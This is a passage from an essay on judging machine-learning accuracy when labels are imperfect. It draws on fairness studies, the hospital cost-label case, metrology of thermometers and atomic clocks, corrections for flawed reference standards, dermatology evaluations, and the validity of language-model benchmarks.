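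Most of the fairness methods in these experiments also coped only with biased labels. *How to be fair?* (2024) points out that they failed when the training sample itself misrepresented one group. The exception was a method that used many unlabelled examples to equalize the groups' average predictions.

Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024), in *ABCFair*, found the same reversal without simulating any labels. Their data on 856 school pupils include both people's guesses about how the pupils would do and records of how they actually did. Defrance and colleagues trained models on the guesses, using ten methods for making models fairer. Greater fairness went with lower accuracy when they tested the models on more guesses, but with higher accuracy when they tested them on the actual results. The methods that had handled the apparent trade-off best on the guesses did worse on the actual results. This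 is better evidence than a simulation, but datasets with two sets of labels are rare, and the study uses only one small one. Defrance and colleagues also note that the actual results probably contain some bias.

*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) tested how much damage biased labels do by changing some of the disadvantaged group's positive training labels to negative. Changing even a modest share of the labels made models considerably less fair, and it had a larger effect than leaving members of the group out of the data.

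*ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) applies a similar idea to photographs of celebrities. Annotators had been inconsistent about whether a person's mouth was slightly open, and other researchers had cleaned up those labels. When tested against the cleaned labels, a model trained on them had a 10% higher F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, than a model trained on the originals. The researchers then trained a model on the original labels, but assumed that the annotators' mistakes depended on whether the person was smiling, had high cheekbones or appeared in a blurry picture. This recovered part of the improvement. A developer who knows roughly how the labels go wrong can therefore make a model more accurate by matching them less closely.

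### Health costs as a label for illness

In the best-known case outside the laboratory, American hospitals used a commercial program to choose patients for extra care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined the program's scores for 43,539 white and 6,079 Black patients at a large teaching hospital. The program predicted how much each patient's care would cost, and hospitals used the score to measure how much care the patient needed.

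The program predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. But Black patients cost less than equally ill white patients, partly because they had less access to care, so they tended to be sicker than white patients with the same score. At the score above which the program automatically selected patients, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8.

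Obermeyer and colleagues then trained their own models on the hospital's data, changing only the label. Black patients made up 14.1% of the top 3% when the label was cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The model trained on chronic conditions was worse at finding expensive patients but better at finding ill ones. In a separate simulation, they replaced healthier white patients above the commercial program's cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and white patients at the cut-off were equally ill. This raised the Black share of selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

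*Fairness On The Ground* (Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) cites this case as one in which the usual trade-off did not apply, because the remedy was simply better machine learning, which a hospital that cared only about efficiency might also have adopted. This seems correct if the hospital wants to find ill patients, but an insurer that wanted to forecast its spending would be right to prefer the model trained on costs.

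A better label helped here because cost was a proxy and the hospital already had records of illness. The pneumonia researchers had no better label to switch to, and Tal adds that a standard fairness test would not have revealed their problem. In the earlier example of an invented hospital, the records model predicts each group's recorded death rate exactly, so it would pass a test of whether its predictions are equally reliable for both groups.

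Even the label for illness may be imperfect. Doctors can record only the conditions they have diagnosed, so patients with poor access to care may look healthier than they are. A hospital choosing patients for extra care also presumably wants to know who would benefit from it, which a count of chronic conditions doesn't measure. The better label probably removed much of the error, but some of the remaining error is the kind Tal describes.

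### Whether fairness belongs in the definition of accuracy

Tal writes that when fairness criteria are part of the target's definition, they become part of the standard of accuracy. A critic could reply that this makes it true by definition that meeting the criteria can't reduce accuracy, and that the conflict the definition was supposed to resolve may remain.

Suppose that, because of unequal schools, 50 of 100 applicants from one district could pass a university course, but only 30 of 100 from another could. The university decides to predict who could pass if the schools had been equally good, and estimates that 50 applicants from each district could. A model that accepts 50 from each could be perfectly accurate by that standard. But at least 20 of the students it accepts will fail unless they get extra teaching, and the accuracy figure does not reflect this.

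Some researchers would avoid the problem by keeping fairness out of predictions. Bakalar and colleagues quote the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and others, who hold that "a preference for fairness should not change the choice of estimator". On this view, the university should predict as accurately as it can who will pass, and then decide openly how many places to give each district. This has the advantage of making the trade-off visible. But the university must still choose what to predict. For example, a more accurate forecast of costs would not have helped the Black patients in Obermeyer and colleagues' study.

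The main reply to the critic is that choosing the labels already involved a moral choice. Whoever chose cost as the label treated patients with cheap illnesses as patients with little need, whether or not they meant to. Cooper and Abrams therefore ask researchers to state such assumptions as explicitly as mathematical ones, and to check whether their conclusions hold when the assumptions change. The reply shows that label matching isn't neutral, but not that every alternative target is good or that the university's critic has no valid complaint.

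Philosophers have a related dispute about whether learning algorithms can be free of values. Gabbrielle Johnson argued in 2024 that they can't, because data never fully determine what to conclude from them and social values help to settle the rest. Sterkenburg (2025), in *Values in Machine Learning*, thinks this argument reaches its conclusion too quickly. On Sterkenburg's account, a fairness criterion can be seen as a "refined accuracy criterion" that people choose when they state the problem. How to learn from the data is a later choice, for which there are often purely scientific reasons. Sterkenburg accepts that value judgements are unavoidable in practice and that the two stages are hard to keep apart. The distinction is still useful here, because people's values can determine which problem a model should solve without determining whether it solves it correctly.

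One way to tell whether a departure from the labels corrects a model or gives up accuracy for another goal is to ask whether evidence could show the change to be wrong. Doctors who raise the predicted risk for patients with asthma are claiming that those patients would be at higher risk on an ordinary ward, and evidence could show that they are wrong. If asthma made no difference there, the change would make the model less accurate, even if it seemed fair. But a university that would accept equal numbers from both districts whatever the evidence about the applicants is making a decision about fairness. That decision may well be right, but the university should report the expected number of failures alongside it and not count it as a gain in accuracy.

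## Whether a target nobody can observe can serve as a standard

If nobody can observe a target variable, it is hard to see how anyone could check whether a model's predictions are close to it. A developer whose model matches only 70% of the labels can claim that the labels are wrong and the model is right. If a rival's model matches 90%, the developer can claim that the rival's model has merely learned the labels' bias. Either claim could be true, but Tal's definition of accuracy doesn't by itself provide a way to find out. A developer judged by match rate at least risks a bad result, which it seems could always be explained away if the standard were an unobservable target.

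Operationalists avoid the problem, but they can't say that a correctly performed biopsy missed a cancer. Anyone who wants to say that has to explain how evidence can bear on a quantity that nobody observes.

### The first thermometer

Physicists once had this problem with temperature. To find out whether mercury expands evenly as it gets hotter, they had to compare its volume with its temperature, but to measure its temperature they needed a thermometer they already trusted. The philosopher Hasok Chang discusses this circularity in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). Bas van Fraassen makes the related point in *Scientific Representation* (2008) that the questions of what temperature is and what counts as measuring it cannot be answered independently.

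Chang describes how the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault tested thermometers in the 1840s without a trusted one to compare them with. Regnault assumed only that a bath of liquid has one temperature at a time, so two thermometers that give different readings for it can't both be right. Mercury thermometers made of different kinds of glass gave different readings at high temperatures. The readings of air thermometers differed much less, even when Regnault filled them with air of different densities. He could therefore reject mercury as a standard without knowing the true temperature of anything.

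Regnault's comparisons of thermometers show that people can discover that an instrument is wrong about a quantity they cannot observe independently. Agreement among air thermometers did not prove them right, though, because they could all have shared an error. Physicists needed the theory of heat to work out how far a real gas departs from an ideal one.

### How metrologists handle an ideal that no clock meets

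Tal's main example is the second, which is defined as the duration of 9,192,631,770 periods of the radiation from a particular transition in a caesium-133 atom. The definition assumes that the atom is undisturbed by magnetic or gravitational fields, heat radiation or other atoms. No laboratory has such an atom. Over a dozen atomic clocks worldwide, called primary frequency standards, come close, but they tick at slightly different rates and metrologists regard none as completely accurate.

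Metrologists deal with this in roughly five steps:

1. They state the ideal conditions in the definition.
2. They list the ways in which a particular clock departs from those conditions.
3. They estimate how much each departure changes the clock's frequency, using theory and experiments in which they deliberately vary the conditions.
4. They correct for these effects and state how uncertain the corrections are.
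5. When they calibrate another clock against this one, they include both the corrections and the uncertainty.

The density of the atoms illustrates the third step. Caesium atoms in a clock disturb one another, and physicists can't remove all but one of them, but they can run the clock at several densities and work out what its frequency would be at zero density. Suppose that, compared with a steady oscillator, the clock runs 10 units fast at its normal density and 14 units fast at twice that density. If the effect is proportional to density, the clock would run 6 units fast at zero density, so the other atoms account for 4 of the 10 units. If each reading is uncertain by 0.5 units, the extrapolated figure is uncertain by about 1.1 units, which becomes part of the clock's stated uncertainty.

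Other laboratories can then test these estimates. Suppose metrologists estimate that clock A runs 9 units fast compared with the ideal second and clock B runs 4 units fast, each give or take 2. Nobody can compare either clock with the ideal, but metrologists can measure the difference between the two clocks. If both estimates are right, A should run about 5 units faster than B, give or take 2.8. A measured difference of 6 would fit, but 15 would mean that at least one estimate was wrong or its uncertainty was too small.

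This answers the objection for clocks. A laboratory can't excuse a deviant clock just by pointing out that the ideal second is unobservable. It has to say what disturbs the clock and by how much, and other people can check. The check would miss an error shared by both clocks, so it helps to have clocks of different designs and a theory of what can go wrong.

Metrology differs most clearly from label matching in the fifth step. If technicians adjusted a cheaper clock to match A exactly, it would also run 9 units fast. Metrologists avoid this by allowing for A's estimated error, whereas a developer who scores a model against test labels treats any errors in those labels as correct.

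### How far the comparison with clocks goes

Tal acknowledges many differences between clocks and predictive models, including that a machine-learning model describes data rather than the process that produced them. Two other differences matter more for the objection. Physicists have a detailed theory of caesium atoms and several clocks built and run by different people, while a hospital may have nothing comparable.

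Something like the density experiment is possible in hospitals. In the earlier invented example, patients with asthma die of pneumonia at a rate of 5% in intensive care and 20% on the ward. If one hospital sends 90% of these patients to intensive care and another sends 50%, their death rates among these patients will be 6.5% and 12.5%. A straight line through those two points reaches 20% when nobody goes to intensive care, the correct risk on the ward.

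But this works only if the hospitals choose patients at random, and doctors usually keep the mildest cases on the ward. Suppose half of the patients have mild cases, with a death rate of 2.5% in intensive care and 10% on the ward, and the other half have severe cases, with rates of 7.5% and 30%. The averages are still 5% and 20%. If both hospitals fill their ward places with mild cases, their death rates will be 5.75% and 8.75%, and the line will reach 12.5% instead of 20%. Physicists have theoretical reasons to expect a particular relationship between density and frequency, but a hospital would need to know how its doctors chose which patients to keep on the ward.

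Data from many hospitals don't necessarily provide independent checks. If all 78 hospitals in the pneumonia project tended to give patients with asthma extra care, that care would bias their data in the same direction, so agreement among the hospitals wouldn't rule out the bias.

The vocabulary of metrology also fits some medical predictions better than others. Lanza, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) explain in *Machine learning for metrology in manufacturing* that a measurement assigns a quantity and its uncertainty, whereas sorting parts into good and defective only assigns a category. A risk of death is a quantity, but "malignant" is a category, so a developer has to give the probability that the label is wrong instead of a margin of error.

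Manufacturing is a good setting for using machine learning to measure things, because engineers can often remeasure a part with a better instrument. In one case that Lanza and colleagues cite, software reduced the average deviation in measuring pores in turbine blades from 188 to 36 micrometres. Yet they still list traceability (a documented chain of calibrations back to a reference) and standard ways of stating uncertainty as unsolved problems for machine learning, and hospitals are unlikely to be further ahead.

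### Reporting accuracy as a range

Even without a theory of how the labels go wrong, developers can report what a match rate implies about accuracy. Suppose a model that sorts lesions into two classes matches 86% of the labels, and there is good reason to think that between 5% and 15% of the labels are wrong. If the label errors are independent of the model's errors, the earlier formula for measured accuracy gives

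true accuracy = (0.86 − e) / (1 − 2e),

where e is the share of wrong labels. This is 90% if e is 5%, and reaches 100% if e is 14%. A higher value of e would put the model's accuracy above 100%, so, sampling error aside, independence and an error rate of 15% can't both be right.

Without the assumption of independence, true accuracy can differ from the match rate by as much as the share of wrong labels. The table applies both calculations to this model and to a worse one.

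| Labels matched | True accuracy if errors are independent | True accuracy without that assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 86% | 90–100% | 71–100% |
| 60% | 61–64% | 45–75% |

The second row shows that label errors can't excuse every poor score. If a model matches 60% of the labels and at most 15% of the labels are wrong, the model can't be right more than 75% of the time. A developer who claims higher accuracy would have to argue that more than 15% of the labels are wrong, which someone could test by having experts re-read a sample.

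These ranges leave out sampling error, which with 1,000 test cases would lower the bottom of the 86% model's ranges to about 88% and 69%. They also leave out any difference between a correct label and the target. If correct labels could differ from the target in up to another 10% of cases, the bottom of the wider range would fall from 71% to 61%, before sampling error.

The upper limit on wrong labels is the hardest part to justify. In the study by Haggenmüller and colleagues, the panel disagreed with the local pathologist in 14.9% of cases. At least one of them must have been wrong each time, so their error rates average at least 7.45%. But this doesn't set an upper limit, because both could also have been wrong in cases where they agreed.

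### Correcting for an imperfect reference standard

Medical researchers have long had to evaluate new tests against flawed ones. Mermel (2021), in *Evaluation of artificial intelligence on a reference standard based on subjective interpretation*, quotes a definition that requires a reference standard only to be "the best available method". Such a method may still be wrong fairly often, but researchers can correct for its errors if they know how often they occur.

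Suppose a biopsy procedure detects 90% of malignant lesions and correctly clears 95% of benign ones. A model produces these results on 1,000 lesions:

| | Biopsy positive | Biopsy negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model flags | 166 | 94 | 260 |
| Model clears | 54 | 686 | 740 |
| Total | 220 | 780 | 1,000 |

Scored against the biopsies, the model has a sensitivity of 166 / 220, or 75%. To correct for the biopsies' errors, let M be the number of lesions that are really malignant. The biopsies should be positive for 0.9M + 0.05(1,000 − M) lesions, and setting this equal to 220 gives M = 200. Let x be the number of malignant lesions the model flags, so it also flags 260 − x benign ones. If the model and the biopsies err independently, both should be positive for 0.9x + 0.05(260 − x) lesions. Setting this equal to 166 gives x = 180. The model's true sensitivity is 180 / 200, or 90%, so many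 of its apparent misses were errors in the biopsies.

The correction can also go badly wrong. Suppose the model still detects 180 of the 200 malignant lesions, but the 20 it misses are the same 20 that the biopsies miss. The model and the biopsies are then both positive for 184 lesions instead of 166, and the same calculation gives x = 201, one more than the number of malignant lesions. A researcher might attribute the extra one to chance and conclude that the model misses no malignant lesions, when it misses one in ten.

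### Estimating error rates from agreement

If nobody knows the reference standard's error rates, researchers can try to estimate them from how often several readers agree. They do this with a latent class model, which treats the true class as a hidden variable. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) traces the model's use for human labels to a method that Dawid and Skene published in 1979.

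A simple case shows how this is possible. Suppose there are two classes, each reader is right equally often on both, and the readers' errors are independent. If reader i is right with probability aᵢ, let dᵢ = 2aᵢ − 1. Readers i and j then agree with probability (1 + dᵢdⱼ) / 2. Suppose readers 1 and 2 agree on 78% of lesions, readers 1 and 3 on 74%, and readers 2 and 3 on 71%. The products of their d values are then 0.56, 0.48 and 0.42, so

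d₁² = (0.56 × 0.48) / 0.42 = 0.64.

If the readers do better than guessing, d₁ is 0.8 and reader 1 is right 90% of the time. The same method gives 85% for reader 2 and 80% for reader 3, without anyone seeing the correct answers. Two readers would not be enough, because one rate of agreement can't determine two error rates.

All of this depends on conditional independence, which means that once the true class is fixed, one reader's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. Suppose all three readers are right 80% of the time, but readers 1 and 2 learned the same rules and always give the same answer, while reader 3 errs independently. Readers 1 and 2 agree on every lesion, and each agrees with reader 3 on 68% of them. The calculation then estimates that readers 1 and 2 are right 100% of the time and reader 3 only 68%, even though all three are equally accurate.

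A model trained on pathologists' labels can repeat their mistakes, much like a reader who copies them. Models and doctors may also make the same mistakes because some images are hard for both. *When AI and Experts Agree on Error* examines skin images that neural networks consistently misclassified. Dermatologists' chance-corrected agreement with the labels was 0.61 on a comparison set but only 0.08 on these images. Their agreement with one another fell less, from 0.46 to 0.28, which suggests that they sometimes gave the same wrong answer. The two kinds of agreement are calculated with different formulas, so the comparison is rough, but the results are hard to explain if the dermatologists' errors were independent.

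Researchers can include shared errors in a latent class model, but they then need more readers or assumptions about how the errors are related. *STABLEVAL* (2026) estimates a separate table of typical mistakes for each annotator and also proposes applying the method to language models that judge other models' answers. Such judges may well share mistakes if they learned from similar text.

Using different kinds of evidence probably helps more than adding readers of the same image. For endometriosis, in which tissue like the lining of the womb grows elsewhere, doctors can use ultrasound, magnetic resonance imaging, surgery and examination of tissue. *The problem with the 'truth'* notes that these often disagree and proposes labels that give a likelihood of disease instead of a yes or no. Such labels show uncertainty that a yes or no would hide. But if the likelihood is only the share of tests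 or doctors in favour of the diagnosis, it measures disagreement, and someone still has to check how often patients with a 70% label have the disease.

### Dermatology models under uncertain labels

*Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth* (Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea of an uncertain standard to models that choose among 419 skin conditions. Six dermatologists looked at photographs of each case and ranked the conditions they thought possible. An earlier study, *A deep learning system for differential diagnosis of skin diseases* (2019), had combined such rankings by giving a condition 1 point for first place, 1/2 for second and 1/3 for third. In that study, two panels of three dermatologists agreed on the main diagnosis only 71% of the time. A model that always reproduced one panel's main diagnosis would therefore have matched the other panel's in 71% of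 cases.

Stutz and colleagues give an example in which this method hides a possible melanoma. Five of the six dermatologists listed melanoma for the lesion, but haemangioma, a harmless growth of blood vessels, scores about 3.5 points to melanoma's 3.3 if tied conditions share a rank. A model that included haemangioma but not melanoma in its three guesses would be scored as correct.

Stutz and colleagues instead used the rankings to draw 1,000 plausible sets of probabilities for the conditions in each case. They then counted how often a model's three guesses included the most likely condition. For this lesion, the model that left out melanoma was right in 70% of the draws under one statistical model and 52% under another. A second model, which listed both conditions, was right in at least 99% under both.

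The main diagnosis was substantially uncertain in at least a quarter of the cases. With a medium level of trust in the dermatologists, a model's accuracy across the whole test varied by up to 4 percentage points between the most and least favourable draws, which could easily exceed the gap between two competing models. When the researchers required a model's two or three guesses to match the two or three most likely conditions exactly, scores dropped sharply and the models' ranking changed.

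The range depends on how much to trust the dermatologists. Stutz and colleagues don't claim to know this, so they repeat the evaluation at different levels of trust. Complete trust gives a single score. They also assume that the dermatologists' answers are independent once the underlying probabilities are fixed. If all six misread a poor photograph in the same way, the calculation would show little uncertainty. The 4 points therefore describe the effect of disagreement among dermatologists, and the models' error in identifying the patients' actual conditions could be much greater.

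Stutz and colleagues discussed some of the most uncertain cases with two dermatologists, who mostly attributed the uncertainty to missing information or inconclusive images and seldom to the annotators. More opinions about the same photographs wouldn't fix either problem, but a biopsy or a later examination might.

### Convergent and discriminant evidence

Psychologists measure traits such as conscientiousness without a theory comparable to the physics of caesium atoms. One of their methods, which resembles Regnault's, is to check whether different tests of the same trait agree (convergent evidence) and whether they agree with each other more than with tests of other traits (discriminant evidence). Researchers have begun to apply this method to language-model benchmarks, which are often presented as measures of equally abstract things.

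In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 of these benchmarks. About 78% came with a definition of what they were meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% of the papers offered evidence of construct validity, and this is a lenient count because it includes papers that only argued that their tasks were realistic. About 35% compared the benchmark with others on a similar subject. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, although in metrology a measurement is incomplete without a statement of uncertainty.

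Bean and colleagues show how a test can fail to measure its target even if every answer in the key is right. AIME is a mathematics exam taken without calculators, so its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. A language model's score on it doesn't predict how the model would do with larger numbers.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks to test whether the benchmarks agreed with one another. They dropped four that barely separated the models and four whose results depended too much on the format of the answers, then compared how the remaining 48 ranked the models.

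Reasoning tests ranked the models in similar orders, but knowledge tests often agreed with them just as closely, so the two labels did not clearly distinguish different abilities. Among safety tests, even benchmarks that were all supposed to measure the same concept, such as bias, often agreed weakly or ranked models in roughly opposite orders. The scoring method also mattered, since benchmarks that used a language model as a judge resembled each other more than benchmarks about the same concept did.

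One question in BBQ, a test of social bias, describes a man and a woman who both go to the gym and asks which of them is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might choose the man, but so might a model that reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that the average correlation of BBQ's accuracy score with reasoning benchmarks was 0.15 higher than with other bias benchmarks (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). Companies often report this score as their only measure of bias, so a model that looks less biased may just be better at reasoning.

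Some benchmarks passed. Models that ranked high on tests of refusing harmful requests tended strongly to rank low on tests of not refusing harmless ones, as one would expect if caution helps on the first and hurts on the second.

A strong correlation between two tests doesn't show that they measure the same thing. Among schoolchildren, height and vocabulary are strongly correlated because both increase with age, but height isn't a measure of vocabulary. Similarly, stronger language models may do better at both reasoning and knowledge without the two being the same ability. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not remove the effect of general ability, and that weak agreement among safety tests may mean that a concept such as bias has several parts. Tests that share a mistake will also agree. Correlations can show that a score probably doesn't mean what its name suggests, but they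 don't show what it should mean.

### Models with similar scores that measure differently

Regnault's comparison also works for trained models. In *What Do Learned Models Measure?*, Žliobaitė (2026) trained two models to infer air temperature from partly different sets of chemical sensors. They had similar errors on later data and lost accuracy at similar rates when Žliobaitė added noise to the inputs. But the difference between their estimates changed systematically with the actual temperature, by a few tenths of a degree. Žliobaitė calls this a failure of measurement stability, which requires equally acceptable versions of the same training process to produce models that measure the same thing.

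Žliobaitė concludes that neither model's output counts as a proper measurement of temperature, though either may still be useful for prediction. This seems too strict. Atomic clocks also disagree systematically, and metrologists respond by estimating each clock's deviation. The data here included the actual temperature, so one could estimate and correct each model's deviation too.

Comparing models is more useful when nobody has the right answer. Suppose developers trained one pneumonia model with asthma among its inputs and another without it. If few patients had asthma, the two models might score almost the same but give different predictions for those patients, which would show doctors which cases to examine. However, agreement between models doesn't guarantee accuracy. If every model used asthma and learned from the same hospitals, they would probably all predict a lower risk for patients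 with asthma.

### Whether annotators are measuring the same thing

Comparing instruments makes sense only if they are meant to measure the same quantity, which is sometimes in doubt with human labels. Chew and colleagues treat each label as a measurement that can go wrong because the item is hard, the annotator has a lasting tendency such as strictness, or the annotator is tired or distracted. They also allow that annotators may have different but consistent ideas of the right answer.

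To test whether annotators share one truth or each have their own, they used the dataset described earlier, in which four annotators judged one another's labels and explanations. If there is one shared truth, most of the variation in these judgements should come from the items, since some are hard for everyone. If each annotator has a separate truth, more of the variation should come from who gave the label and from particular pairs of annotators who understand each other well.

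| Source of variation | Estimated variance |
|---|---|
| Who was judging | 1.16 |
| Which item | 0.94 |
| Particular pairs of labeller and judge | 0.23 |
| Who gave the label | 0.02 |

Chew and colleagues conclude that the data fit individual truths better. That is doubtful by their own test, because the items account for much more variation than the labellers and the pairs combined. The largest remaining source is how strict each labeller was, and labellers can differ in strictness while sharing the same idea of a right answer. With only four labellers, none of the figures for people can be very precise. The method is still valuable because it lets developers check whether a single target makes sense before they report how close a model is to it.

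### Which targets are within reach

The metrologists' method needs a clear definition of the target, some knowledge of how the labels differ from it, and a source of evidence that doesn't share their errors. Many physical quantities meet these conditions. Hidden disease often comes fairly close to meeting them, because a second biopsy, another kind of scan or several years of follow-up can reveal what the first test missed.

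It is harder to know whether a melanoma would have harmed the patient, because doctors remove it before anyone can find out. Nobody can observe a patient's outcome under a treatment they did not receive either, although similar patients who did receive it provide some evidence. In the invented hospital, some patients with asthma stayed on the ward, so it is possible to give a range for a model's accuracy about death rates there.

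The original pneumonia project had no such evidence about treatment at home. Concepts such as reasoning or harmlessness often have no agreed definition. Predicting who could pass a university course if schools had been equally good also lacks a defined target until someone says what equally good schools would be like.

In these cases, developers can't yet give a useful range for a model's accuracy about the target, but they may still know the direction of an error. In the pneumonia project, the developers had good reason to think that the records understated the risk for patients with asthma. That was enough to reject a rule that treated asthma as a reason to send someone home, even though nobody could say how accurate the corrected model was.
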